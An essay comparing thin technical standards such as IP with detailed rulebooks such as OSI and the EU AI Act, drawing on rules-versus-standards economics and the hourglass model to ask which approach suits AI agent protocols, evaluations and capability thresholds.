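# Minimal interoperable standards and comprehensive rulebooks: which kept pace with technology, and what that predicts for AI

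## What the two approaches are, and how to tell whether one kept pace

A technical standard is an agreed, written way of doing something, such as how thick to make a bank card, how to cut a screw thread, or in what order two computers exchange messages. Standards let engineers fit together parts from different makers and let buyers know what they are getting. Some technologies rely on standards of a few pages that leave nearly everything else to the people who build on them. Others have detailed rules, often backed by law, that set out in advance how people may build, test and use them. Governments and companies now face that choice over artificial intelligence, and advocates on each side cite the record of earlier technologies. Using that record requires clear definitions of the two approaches and a way to tell whether each kept up with its technology.

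Lawyers use the word "standard" in the opposite sense from engineers. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) points out that in legal writing a standard is vague by design and a rule is exact. For example, a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, while a limit of 60 miles per hour is a rule. Technical standards resemble the lawyers' rules. A better name for the lawyers' "standard" is an open-ended norm, a legal requirement in general terms ("reasonable care") that courts and regulators fill in case by case.

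### Two ends of a scale

A thin standard is a short shared specification that fixes only what parties need to work together. The Internet Protocol, or IP, is the textbook case. The internet moves data in packets, small blocks that each carry the sender's and recipient's addresses, and a protocol is the set of rules machines follow to exchange them. IP fixes the layout of the packet and the form of the addresses. It leaves open what the packet contains and whether it travels by cable or radio. Thaler and Aboba (2008) repeat the engineers' slogan for this, "Everything over IP and IP over Everything", in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*

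A comprehensive rulebook tries to settle in advance, and in detail, most questions about how people build, test and use a technology. The EU's AI Act, a current example, sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. For high-risk systems, it requires documentation, a formal assessment of compliance, and monitoring once they are on the market. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of global turnover.

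Most regimes fall between these two, and where each one falls depends on how many choices it fixes, who may change those choices, and what happens to those who ignore them.

The most visible of these is the number of choices a standard fixes. ISO 27001, an international standard on how a firm manages its information security, fixes far more than IP does (risk assessments, controls, records) but does not dictate the design of the firm's products. A good thin standard fixes only a few things, but it is rigid about them. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that oversees the design of internet protocols, repeats an old lesson from email: protocols with few options spread everywhere, while those with many become obscure. Each option is one more thing that two products can implement differently while both follow the standard.

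Who may change the text varies just as much. Most standards come from a standards body, an organisation in which technical experts draft specifications in committees. Two such bodies, ISO and IEC, accounted for about 80 percent of international product standards when Büthe and Mattli (2010) described the system in *Standards for global markets*. Formal adoption usually takes a supermajority vote. Participants come mainly from firms, and consumer groups and other non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented. The internet's main standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), has no members and takes no votes. It works by rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the group must address every objection but need not accommodate every one. A chair may go ahead over a standing objection if the group has honestly weighed it, but a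 hundred people in favour may not be enough if five have raised a technical problem that nobody has answered. Some standards have a single owner, as when one company's design becomes the one everybody uses. A statute is usually the hardest text to change, since that takes a legislature.

Regimes also differ in what happens to those who ignore the text. Büthe and Mattli stress that a standard is voluntary until a law adopts it, though large buyers may still make compliance a condition of the order. A regime can therefore become thinner or heavier without any change to its text. If a town council writes a one-page specification for fire-hose couplings into its building code, the text is still thin, but ignoring it becomes an offence. What "thin" or "heavy" means therefore depends on which of the three measures is being used.

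### Connection and conduct

Hose couplings also show the first of two different jobs that a standard can do. When fire destroyed much of central Baltimore in the early twentieth century, crews came from as far away as New York. Büthe and Mattli recount that these crews largely had to stand by because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. A coupling specification is a connection standard, which settles how systems join up or exchange messages. Nobody has to police a connection standard, because a crew with odd couplings cannot draw water and a computer that formats its packets in its own way cannot reach other computers.

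A conduct standard specifies how a system, or the people who run it, should behave, and the incentives can work against adopting it. For example, every network could check that packets leaving it carry a genuine sender's address, and drop those that do not. This would stop attackers from using forged addresses to send thousands of requests in a victim's name, which flood the victim with replies. The IETF published this remedy around 2000. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020), in *SAVing the Internet*, explain why it has spread unevenly. The network that filters pays for the equipment and upkeep, while the benefit goes to others. Customers cannot easily see whether their provider filters, so filtering does little for its reputation. And because an attacker needs only a few networks that do not filter, each network that does achieves less than it might.

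About 22% of the networks in Lone and colleagues' data did not comply, roughly two decades after the standard was published. A closer look at 334 internet providers in 61 countries found some unprotected addresses at 250 of them. *Grey Rhino Warning* (2025) put the share of networks that let senders forge addresses at 21.4% for the older kind of internet address and 25.9% for the newer. Those figures come from CAIDA, an internet-measurement group whose *State of IP Spoofing* counts only the latest test from each address within the past year. Lone and colleagues add that operators who have never heard of the problem are less likely to run the test, so the true share may well be higher.

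Lone and colleagues read the same numbers more optimistically, finding it remarkable that so many networks filter given the incentives. A conduct standard can have some effect without enforcement because some operators care about security for its own sake. Mueller and Yoo expect other forces to help with AI, including the threat of regulation, liability for negligence, and public embarrassment. But they concede that a firm benefits from adopting standards that let products work together, while a standard against biased algorithms, for example, may cost it money and bring it nothing in the short term.

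Abbott and Snidal's *International "Standards" and International Governance* explains the distinction using game theory. Connection is a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, because once most people have chosen a side, nobody gains by using the other. Conduct is often a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all complied, but each does best by not complying while the others do.

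Connection standards also have a limit, because they enforce themselves only once a fair number of people have joined. The first telephone owner had nobody to call, and Thaler and Aboba see a real risk for early users of a protocol, since others may never adopt it. They recommend designing protocols that benefit the first adopter even if nobody else joins, and they find that the most successful protocols fill a real need and can be adopted piece by piece.

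Many technologies need both connection standards and conduct standards. A domain name is a readable label, such as a company's web address, that the network translates into a numerical one. It needs a connection standard because it is useful only if everybody's machines look it up in the same system. A web certificate is a signed digital file that lets a browser check that a site controls the domain name it displays. The file's format is also a matter of connection, but how carefully the issuer checks applicants is a matter of conduct, because a careless issuer saves money while the loss falls on people who visit an impostor's site. But a browser maker can refuse certificates from careless issuers, and an issuer that browsers reject has nothing to sell. A party that can shut out those who ignore a standard is a gatekeeper, and it can give a conduct standard some of the force that connection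 standards have by nature.

### Four tests of pace

"Keeping pace" can mean several things, and a regime may manage one and miss another.

The simplest test is whether usable rules arrived in time, meaning before a bad or incompatible practice became hard to undo. The Collingridge dilemma makes this difficult. As Vermeer (2024) explains in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a young technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to see, and by the time the effects are plain the technology is hard to change. Early rules therefore run a high risk of being wrong, so a second test is whether the rule-makers revised the text when the technology changed. Mueller and Yoo complain that firms must obey mandatory specifications, however outdated, until the regulator updates them, though they acknowledge in a footnote that regulators can soften this with waivers.

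The third test is whether new uses could appear without any revision. Thaler and Aboba call a protocol "wildly successful" when it far outgrows the purpose or the scale its designers had in mind, as IP did. The opposite case is the EU's INSPIRE Directive of 2007, which set common specifications for environmental data. Its designers planned for fixed datasets, and Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* that the specifications clashed with live sensor networks when these appeared. But Thaler and Aboba also warn that a protocol may behave badly in uses its designers never considered, and that popularity attracts attackers.

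The last test is whether the harms in scope stayed bounded. Vermeer defines a governance failure as an outcome widely seen as adverse that results from a breach of existing controls. That definition is too narrow for judging pace, because a regime can also fail while everyone obeys it, if the technology causes harm in a way the rule-makers did not foresee. The test also depends on which harms count as in scope, since a minimal standard with no safety goals could always pass. It is therefore fair to judge a regime by the harms that it, or the law relying on it, was meant to limit, and to note separately the harms it left to others.

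Delay consists of revision lag and adoption lag. Revision lag is the time from a recognised need for a rule, or for a change to it, to the published text. Adoption lag is the time from publication to use by most of those the rule concerns. The rule against forged addresses was published around 2000. It needed some revision because networks that carry other networks' traffic risked dropping legitimate packets if they followed it, and a later document made several improvements. But the original plainly applied to ordinary internet providers, and their delay has been in adoption. Thaler and Aboba would wait five to ten years before calling an average protocol a failure. The IAB separates the first move to a technology from the later move to its updated versions, so adoption lag starts again with each revision.

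A rule can be written quickly but adopted slowly, as an invented case shows. Electric scooters spread through a country where every maker uses a different charging plug and the cheaper batteries sometimes catch fire. Six months after the first complaints, the manufacturers publish a four-page plug standard, but they are slow to redesign their models, and most take another five years to use it. Parliament takes three years from the same complaints to write a 400-page battery code, but most sellers comply within a year because shops may sell nothing else. The battery code is therefore in common use after four years and the plug standard after five and a half, though timing only the drafting would put the plug standard well ahead.

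Then, in the seventh year, somebody invents a safer and cheaper battery. It charges through the standard plug without any change to the standard, so the plug standard passes the test on new uses. The battery code fails that test because it prescribes testing procedures that make sense only for the old chemistry, which keeps the better battery off the market until Parliament amends the text. But fires have fallen by nine-tenths under the code, so it passes the test on harm. The plug standard does not address fires. Which regime "kept pace" depends on which of the four tests is used, and someone who reports only one can choose the test that favors their side.

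### The question for AI

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that takes actions on a user's behalf over many steps instead of only answering questions. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, mentions agents that write and debug code for hours, manage email and calendars, and shop. Engineers and officials are now working on, or arguing over, standards for agent behaviour, evaluation protocols and capability thresholds. An evaluation protocol is an agreed procedure for testing what a model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions and for reporting the results. A capability threshold is the level of ability, or of some proxy such as the computing power used in training, at which extra duties begin. In each area, would a thin standard or a comprehensive rulebook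 be more likely to keep pace?

The internet is the usual comparison because it grew from a small research project to global use on short, open specifications. Vermeer thinks its early development might be a best case for governance led by the private sector, with the US government as funder and early customer. Faveri and colleagues contrast its protocols with OSI, a rival design that came out of a formal, top-down process. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a White House adviser made the same comparison at a summit in India in February 2026. He argued that closed national networks had never reached the scale of the web, and that AI agents should follow the open model. The company representatives beside him agreed and offered their own protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links AI systems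 to tools and data.

The internet's most successful standards, IP above all, let systems connect, but much of what people want from AI standards concerns conduct. The difference is easy to miss because "interoperability" can mean either systems that connect or rules that agree across borders, which Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call technical and regulatory interoperability. Wasi and colleagues call for "interoperability protocols" for AI, but they propose a machine-readable label on which a developer reports a system's bias, energy use and sources of data. A shared format would make such labels easy to read and compare, but it would not give a developer with bad figures any reason to fill one in. Wasi and colleagues look to government purchasing rules to supply that reason.

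Vermeer instead divides AI by risk. He considers the internet's model suitable for AI that poses minimal risks, and something closer to the control of nuclear technology suitable for AI that could do broad harm, takes great resources to build, and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. This differs from the distinction between connection and conduct, because either kind of standard can apply to both low-risk and high-risk AI. For example, an agent protocol is still a connection standard when dangerous agents use it. Requiring agents to identify themselves to the people they deal with is a conduct standard, even for agents that only book restaurants.

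## Theory: when a small specification should outlast a detailed one

Whether a minimal standard or a comprehensive rulebook will last depends partly on how often circumstances change and partly on what people turn out to need from it. Legal economists have studied the cost of settling questions in advance, and computer scientists have studied how much a shared layer should promise to the systems built on it. The strongest arguments for detailed rules are based on a different problem, harm to people outside the arrangement.

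### When it pays to settle a question in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow asked who works out what the law requires, and when. A lawmaker who writes an exact rule does this work at the start, through research and drafting. A lawmaker who writes an open-ended norm does little of it at the start, so everyone who acts under the norm, and every court that applies it, must work out what a term like "reasonable" means.

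In an invented example, a detailed rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, and an open-ended norm costs 10 to write and 5 per use. After n uses the rule has cost 100 + n and the norm 10 + 5n, which are equal at n = 22.5. The norm is therefore cheaper for up to 22 uses, after which the rule is cheaper by a margin that grows with each use.

If the technology then forces lawmakers to rewrite both texts every year, the rule needs those 22.5 uses every year to break even. If only the rule needs rewriting, it needs 25 uses a year after the first, because the norm has no further drafting cost. Suppose people use either text 15 times a year for five years and the norm never needs rewriting. The norm then costs 385 in total. The rule costs 175 if it lasts all five years, 575 if lawmakers rewrite it every year, and 375, about the same as the norm, if they rewrite it every second year. Which text costs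 less depends on the number of uses between rewrites, so a detailed rule can still suit a fast-moving technology if people use it often enough.

AI has cases at both extremes. A format for messages between agents and tools may be used millions of times a day, and would be worth drafting even if engineers rewrote it every few months. A rule on how to test the most advanced models for help with biological weapons concerns a few companies and a modest number of releases, and the right test may change with each generation of models. That seems to favour an open-ended norm, but the saving per use also matters. If applying the norm takes months of legal argument each time, or carries a serious risk that the company guesses wrong, a handful of uses may be enough to justify a detailed rule.

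Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas a court gives a norm its content only after they have acted. But a clear rule can still be wrong. A limit of 70 miles per hour catches a careful driver doing 75 on an empty road and misses a reckless one doing 65 in fog.

Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act. A thin standard such as IP is easy to confuse with an open-ended norm because both are short. But IP covers a few things exactly, while "AI systems should be safe and secure" covers nearly everything and is exact about none of it. Kaplow's calculation helps determine when to decide a question. How many questions a shared specification should cover is a separate problem, and the best-known formal treatment of it comes from computer science.

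### The hourglass theorem

Micah Beck's *On the Hourglass Model* (2016, final version 2019) is about layered systems in which the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through a shared middle layer. On the internet that layer is IP, with cables and radio links below it and email, web pages and video calls above. Engineers draw this as an hourglass, with the shared layer as its narrow waist.

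Beck measures a specification by its logical strength, meaning how much it guarantees. Specification A is weaker than specification B if everything A guarantees follows from what B guarantees. For example, a network waist that guarantees to deliver each packet eventually is weaker than one that guarantees to deliver it within a tenth of a second, because any network that meets the second guarantee also meets the first.

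A satellite in high orbit takes about a quarter of a second to relay a signal, so it can support the weak waist, which guarantees only that a packet arrives, but not the strong one, which guarantees arrival within a tenth of a second. Any system that supports the strong waist also supports the weak one. Weakening the guarantee can therefore allow more systems to fit underneath, and it never excludes any that already did.

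Weakening the promise has the opposite effect above the waist, where it can remove applications but never add any. An application that needs only eventual delivery works on either waist, while remote surgery, which needs a prompt response every time, works only on the strong one. In Beck's notation, pre(S) is the set of systems that can support S, and post(S) is the set of things that S can support. If S1 is weaker than S2, then pre(S1) ⊇ pre(S2) and post(S1) ⊆ post(S2).

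*Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) adds that changing a specification's strength sometimes leaves unchanged either the set of networks it can run on or the set of applications it can support. Designers look for such cases. IP does not check for missing packets, so it can run over more kinds of network, and applications lose nothing because the computers at the two ends can do the checking. A guarantee of speed is different, because software at the ends cannot reduce the delay of a satellite link.

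Beck derives a principle of minimal sufficiency from this. The designers list the applications the system must support, then choose a specification just strong enough to support them all. Most of the argument is then about what belongs on the list. Beck calls the choice of necessary applications the most consequential step, and notes that community members have a great incentive to get their own applications included.

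The theorem implies that a weaker waist supports fewer applications, so it does not explain why the internet has so many. Beck credits that variety to a small set of independent operations that people can combine in ways the designers never foresaw, and says that designing for this quality is "still an art". The theorem also applies only when one specification implies the other. Rival designs usually promise different things, in which case neither is weaker.

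A specification's length also doesn't determine its strength. Beck points out in *Minimal Sufficiency*, a post for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, that some very simple statements are logically strong and some very complex ones are weak. "An AI system must never cause harm" is short, but no existing system could satisfy it. A short text is thin in the useful sense only if it also requires little.

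The theorem does not account for time either. In *Minimal Sufficiency and AI Governance*, published in Communications of the ACM, Beck extends the argument to durability: people abandon a voluntary standard once its burdens outweigh its benefits, but they cannot simply abandon a regulation. To last, a voluntary standard therefore has to suit conditions that nobody can yet describe. A weaker standard will fit more of those conditions, and Beck concludes that rules stronger than their goals require can make a standard less widely adopted and shorter-lived.

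By that reasoning, a thin standard should survive changes in the technology beneath it, such as a new kind of cable or chip. It is much less likely to last when people come to want a guarantee that the designers left out.

### The functions that a thin standard leaves out

Security is the usual example. Beck recalls a lecture in which David Clark, one of the internet's architects, said he regretted the lack of security at the shared layer. Beck describes a similar choice in Unix, the operating system whose descendants run most phones and servers. Earlier systems often allowed only privileged code to start a new process (a running program). Unix let ordinary programs do it with one simple operation, and put more sensitive powers in separate, restricted operations. Programmers used this freedom to write new command languages and later to adapt Unix to mobile devices. The same freedom still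 lets a hostile program exhaust a machine by starting processes without end.

Users can sometimes add a missing function on top of a small specification. For example, two computers can encrypt their traffic without help from the network between them. But a victim cannot add protection against a flood of packets with forged addresses, because the packets have already filled the line by the time they arrive. The networks where the packets start have to stop them.

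The waist is slow to change because everything above and below depends on it. Engineers call this ossification, the loss of a protocol's ability to change because deployed equipment depends on its present form. Beck describes the internet's move from the fourth version of IP to the sixth as "glacial". A thin standard can therefore pass the test on new uses for years while failing the test on harm, and the failure becomes harder to fix as more uses depend on the standard.

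Including the safety function from the start has a drawback too. Beck's example is the Grid, a system for sharing scientific computing resources whose promoters also advertised a thin waist. It required every user and every machine to have a certificate from an approved authority. Beck thinks the effect on adoption is open to debate, but a waist without that requirement would certainly have had more possible implementations. If IP had checked identities in the 1980s, the Internet might have been safer and much smaller, but nobody can test this.

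### The case for detail

A specification chosen to suit the parties who adopt it need not suit anyone else. Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer 10 and prevents an expected loss of 30, of which 27 would fall on strangers. Economists call the loss to strangers an externality. Society gains 20 if the developer takes the precaution, but the developer is 7 worse off because it avoids only 3 of its own loss. Whatever its other merits, a standard that makes the precaution optional will probably not lead the developer to take it.

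This argument supports an outside obligation, but only indirectly a detailed one. A one-line law making the developer pay for the whole loss would also work, provided that victims could trace the harm and the developer had the money. Where the harm is scattered, hard to trace or more than the company can pay for, payment afterwards does little, and the authorities need something they can check beforehand. An inspector can check whether a company ran a named test far more easily than whether it took reasonable care.

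Companies can exploit that same feature. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that market pressure leads developers of the most advanced AI to underinvest in safety, but still find it unclear whether this favours rules or principles. A company that nobody trusts should perhaps not interpret a vague principle. But the same company may treat exact rules as boxes to tick or look for loopholes, and they cite Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions as an example. They are more confident that these developers need supervision under either approach.

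Detailed rules also give certainty to those who have to comply. Schuett and colleagues think the leading AI developers can do without much of that detail because they are few and rich. That reasoning does not extend to a small firm that builds on somebody else's model and cannot afford a legal department to guess at what "acceptable risk" means. For such firms, the higher cost per use in Kaplow's model may determine whether they enter the market.

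The remaining argument is about who has the power to fill in what a short text leaves open. Regulators who know less than the industry will lean on the industry's reading, so capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve those it oversees, can happen without bribery. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this danger, along with the accountability gaps that appear when companies interpret their own duties. A detailed text is not a reliable cure, because firms already fill most seats on the committees that write international standards. Detail may only shift their influence from interpretation to drafting, where critics can at least read the result.

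### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose that regulation of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, begin with broad principles, such as a requirement that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent evaluators would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently build up the expertise to judge what they see. The rules would become more specific as good practice emerges and regulators learn.

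For each of nine safety practices, they ask how specific the requirements should be in legislation, in regulation and in voluntary standards, and their answer varies by practice. They think lawmakers can already specify what categories of information a developer must report about a model. But they think requirements to screen training data for dangerous material should stay abstract for now, because nobody fully understands what risks a dataset can create, and a precise rule might do nothing or cause harm. They also warn against premature detail in voluntary standards.

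Such a regime would have a short text but substantial supervision. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before each release. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. This supervision would take the place of the rulebook used elsewhere, and it would cost money for as long as it lasted.

The proposal rests on seven stated assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if some of them fail. The most doubtful is probably that regulators have, or will soon have, enough expertise to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Assessing a safety case is easier than writing the rules for one, but an agency that lacks both staff and access can do neither. The principles would then remain, but each company would in practice decide what they require.

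American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. Schuett and colleagues note that it began with concrete rules from in-house experts and later became more principle-based. This history does not refute the proposal, since those early regulators had expertise that AI regulators mostly lack. But it suggests that the right starting point depends on who knows most at the time, and that a regime's age alone is a poor guide to how detailed it should be.

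The proposal also lacks a test for when to make the switch, but Kaplow's arithmetic provides a rough one. Regulators should write a rule once they expect to apply the same answer often enough, before it goes out of date, to justify the work of drafting it. Reporting formats may reach that point long before methods for detecting a dangerous capability do.

### How far the internet comparison carries

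Mallik Tatipamula and Vinton Cerf, a co-designer of the internet's core protocols, want AI to grow as the internet did, on a shared layer of standard services built on similar design principles. In a sympathetic reply in Communications of the ACM, Beck notes that such a layer would have to cover storage and processing as well as networking. That makes it a larger undertaking than IP, and the call to build it suggests that AI does not have such a layer.

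A more basic objection is that much of AI has no waist to standardise. The theorem applies where designers can state what a layer promises and everything above must go through that layer. An AI model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can write "gives no help to a terrorist" as a promise from which other properties logically follow. The objection is persuasive for conduct standards and tests of dangerous abilities, but weaker for agent protocols, which do sit between varied agents and varied tools. Even these protocols are not yet the only route, because an agent able to use ordinary websites as a person would can bypass them.

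Critics of the comparison also point to abuse. Rough consensus works well when the participants share a problem and can test the solution, but it cannot make networks spend money to protect others, as the slow spread of filtering against forged addresses showed. The internet's standards bodies supplied tools against spam, fraud and floods of traffic but left it to others to use them. Anyone who expects an open process to restrain harmful AI agents needs to explain who will act as gatekeeper.

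The evidence also suffers from selection bias. Beck developed the theorem partly to explain the internet and Unix, the two great successes of minimal design, so they cannot serve as independent tests of it. Minimal standards that nobody adopted are much less well documented.

### What the evidence should show

A thin connection standard should have run on more kinds of equipment than a detailed rival and supported new uses with fewer revisions. The functions it left out should have arrived late, usually at the ends of the system or through a gatekeeper rather than through a change to the shared layer. A detailed connection regime that kept gaining users while its technology changed would be evidence against Beck's principle.

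Detailed rules should do best where the same question comes up thousands of times before the answer changes, and worst where the product changes faster than the rules. Drafting time therefore matters as much as drafting cost, and in Timothy Simcoe's model of committee delay, drafting should take longer as more money depends on the outcome. Bank capital rules allow an unusually direct comparison because regulators have used both simple and complex measures of the same risk.

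For conduct standards, brevity should make little difference to compliance. If compliance costs money and the benefit goes to strangers, adoption should stall well short of universal until a law, a large buyer or a gatekeeper requires it. If a short conduct signal spread almost everywhere with nobody enforcing it, that would be strong evidence that this externality argument is overstated.

Regimes that start from principles are likely to grow more specific as practice settles, if someone outside the regulated firms has the expertise to write the details. Without such people, the principles are likely to stay vague for years or be filled in by industry. If a law sets deadlines before anyone has written the technical details, those details are likely to arrive late.

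## Direct contests: TCP/IP against OSI, and GSM against the American market

Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, two groups of engineers worked on ways for computers of different makes, on different networks, to exchange data. One group wrote a minimal standard, TCP/IP, and the other wrote a comprehensive family of standards, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). This is the closest case to a side-by-side trial of the two approaches, but the groups also differed in money, procedure and timing, which makes the result harder to interpret than its fame suggests.

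### What each design settled

TCP/IP grew out of ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, opened in 1969 to link research computers. Its original software assumed a single uniform network. By the early 1970s ARPA was also building radio and satellite networks, and the old software could not handle their different packet sizes, delays and kinds of failure, as Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond explain in *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026). In the replacement, specified in September 1981, IP passes each packet on independently, without guaranteeing that it will arrive. The Transmission Control Protocol, TCP, runs only on the two computers at the ends, which number the data and resend what is missing, so that a file transfer receives an unbroken stream, but applications need not use it.

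OSI's designers wanted to cover all of computer communication, and their reference model divides it into seven layers. From the bottom up, these are cables and signals, the link between neighbouring machines, routing across networks, transport from end to end, the session between two programs, the presentation of data in a form both can read, and applications such as email. TCP/IP's engineers left the top three to whoever wrote the application. The internet also had standards for email and file transfer, but nobody needed them to connect.

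The two camps also disagreed about how packets should travel. In the datagram, or connectionless, design, the network routes each packet independently. In a virtual circuit, the network first sets up a path between the two computers and then keeps track of what passes along it, as a telephone exchange does with a call. IBM and the telephone monopolies favoured virtual circuits, which resembled their existing business.

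### From the 1975 rejection to the 1995 retreat

An international group of researchers under Vint Cerf spent several years on a datagram design for joining different networks. In 1975 Cerf and the French engineer Louis Pouzin submitted it to the CCITT, the international telephone standards committee, which rejected it as too risky and untested. The historian Andrew Russell's *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013) quotes Pouzin's complaint that the committee accepted packet switching only "as long as it looks just like circuit switching". The CCITT published its own standard, based on virtual circuits, the next year. Cerf resigned as the group's chairman and went to ARPA, where he and Robert Kahn developed TCP/IP with the agency's contractors.

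Many of the others regrouped at ISO, which set up its OSI committee in 1977 at the request of the British computer industry. The first full meeting, in early 1978, brought together dozens of delegates from ten countries. That year the chairman, Charles Bachman, asked how ten competing computer makers, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations would ever agree. Every proposal had to pass through four stages: working draft, draft proposed standard, draft standard and international standard. The reference model alone took until 1983 or 1984 (Russell's article gives both dates), and it was only the framework for the actual protocols.

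ARPA had meanwhile moved its own network to TCP/IP, and on 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the old ARPANET software. Contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected, so the minimal standard got its first large group of users by mandate.

Official opinion still favoured OSI. The National Research Council's *Transport protocols for Department of Defense data networks* (1985) compared TCP and IP with their ISO counterparts and advised the department to move gradually to OSI, and the department agreed. In 1988 the Commerce Department required federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant products from August 1990. The policy looked reasonable at the time, because the internet's managers barred commercial traffic from its subsidised backbone until 1992, and a business that wanted to link different kinds of computer had few other open standards to choose from.

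*Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) says the mandate applied only to new networks and major upgrades, and only where OSI products could do the job. Agencies could buy other protocols for the same network, and their heads could grant waivers. NIST, which issued the rule, had no power to enforce it. Russell's description of the mandate as covering all computers that agencies bought after August 1990 is therefore too broad. Cerf and Mills were writing for the Internet Activities Board and for NIST, and presented OSI and TCP/IP as long-term partners.

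By then OSI's supporters were losing patience. In 1989 one of them, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. In the early 1990s many of the ISO committees writing OSI standards coordinated their work by email over TCP/IP. In May 1995 NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* removed the requirement that agencies specify OSI protocols and referred them to "open, voluntary standards", including those of the IETF. Little of OSI is still in use, though web security relies on X.509, its format for digital certificates.

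TCP/IP plainly accommodated new uses, but revising it went much worse. The World Wide Web arrived in 1991 and ran over TCP and IP without any change to either. By 1992 the designers could see that they had not planned for enough addresses or for routing on such a scale, and some of the internet's leaders proposed adopting a connectionless protocol from OSI. Hundreds of engineers protested and removed those leaders. The internet's own replacement for IP, called IPv6, dates from 1996 but carried only about 1 percent of traffic in 2013.

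### How two designs became one larger one

OSI grew partly because its committee did not choose between datagrams and virtual circuits. Bachman and his colleagues needed the telephone engineers of the CCITT as allies, and neither side would give way, so they put both designs into the standard as options. In 1991, NIST's guide for government buyers still had to cover connection-oriented and connectionless versions of both the network and transport layers.

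When a standard allows a choice of this kind, the committee no longer has to settle the argument, but the customer does. If one supplier builds a network around virtual circuits and another builds one around datagrams, both comply with OSI, but the two networks cannot exchange data without a converter. The problem grows quickly with the number of options, since ten independent either-or choices allow 1,024 different compliant products.

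Cerf and Mills explain that OSI allowed many options, some of them incompatible, so before the US government could buy OSI products, an inter-agency group had to write a "profile", called GOSIP, that picked out one workable subset. NIST had been holding workshops four times a year since 1983 at which suppliers and users agreed on such refinements. The profile still had gaps in August 1990, thirteen years after ISO set up the OSI committee, because the standards for routing, network management and directories were unfinished.

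Some of OSI's detail also built in assumptions about the market. In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, Dave Crocker (2026) recalls that an OSI email address had to name the carrier that handled the mail. People who used several carriers printed several very long addresses on their business cards, identical except for that field. A former Honeywell engineer, in a blog post also called *OSI*, called the separate session and presentation layers his "poster child for unhelpful complexity".

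### Why TCP/IP won

Russell blames OSI's procedure, particularly its openness. ISO's rules let any interested party take part, including rivals with incompatible aims and some who gained from delay. John Day, a US delegate, recalled that IBM's representatives played the other delegates "like a violin". Committees argued over whether a text should read "will comply" or "should comply". US revenues from computer communications also rose from $46 million in 1970 to $4.9 billion in 1988, and Simcoe's model of committee delay would predict slower drafting as the stakes grew.

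Crocker, who worked on internet standards himself, disagrees with the view that TCP/IP's designers had an easier task because they answered to one customer, the Defense Department. He says ARPA paid for the work and occasionally stepped in at important moments, but the daily work was getting very independent people to agree. He puts more weight on the decision rule, which was unanimity in OSI and rough consensus on the internet. He also mentions urgency, and says OSI included everything anyone wanted, while the internet included only what everyone wanted. ISO's formal votes need only a supermajority, so the unanimity he remembers was probably a habit of the working committees.

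Crocker also disputes that OSI was open, because outsiders had to pay for its documents and could not easily join in. He and Russell use the word differently. OSI let organised interests take part, which could plausibly produce more demands, while the internet made its drafts available to anyone, which could produce more corrections.

A third explanation is that the IETF expected running code alongside a proposal, whereas OSI's committees aimed to finish the specification first. Lawrence Landweber, who took part on the internet's side, makes this contrast in *Untold Internet* (2015) and adds that suppliers never fully implemented some OSI standards. Yet in 1975 the CCITT had turned down datagrams because they were untested.

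Public money paid for much of that code. ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency funded researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix, so by the late 1980s a company could load it for free. Equipment makers had to buy the OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. The free code also gave TCP/IP a lead in users. Noel Chiappa (2013), replying to *OSI* on an internet history mailing list, thought Russell's account was accurate but said it gave too little weight to this head start, which he called "really a Big Deal".

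All of these factors favoured TCP/IP, so the outcome does not show how much each one contributed. They are also hard to separate because they depended on one another. OSI's procedure produced the options that made its code hard to write, and subsidy paid for the TCP/IP code that was ready first. Nobody can say whether a broad specification with free documents and working software would have beaten TCP/IP, or whether TCP/IP would have spread without ARPA's money.

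A thin design was not enough without an institution willing to back it. Cerf and Pouzin's 1975 proposal was also a datagram design, but a committee of telephone engineers did not adopt it, and Pouzin's own datagram network in France, Cyclades, lost its government funding between 1975 and 1978. Official backing was not enough either, since OSI lost despite support from the European Community, most national governments and, on paper, the US government. ARPA's support was of a different kind. It paid people to write software and then cut off those who did not use it, while the OSI mandate required agencies to prefer products that were often incomplete, and allowed exceptions.

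The events of 1992 are some evidence that OSI's breadth doesn't fully explain its failure. That year, the internet's engineers rejected the OSI protocol most like IP, even though it addressed a real weakness in IP. By then, loyalty and the number of existing users mattered at least as much as the merits of a specification.

### Europe's single mobile standard

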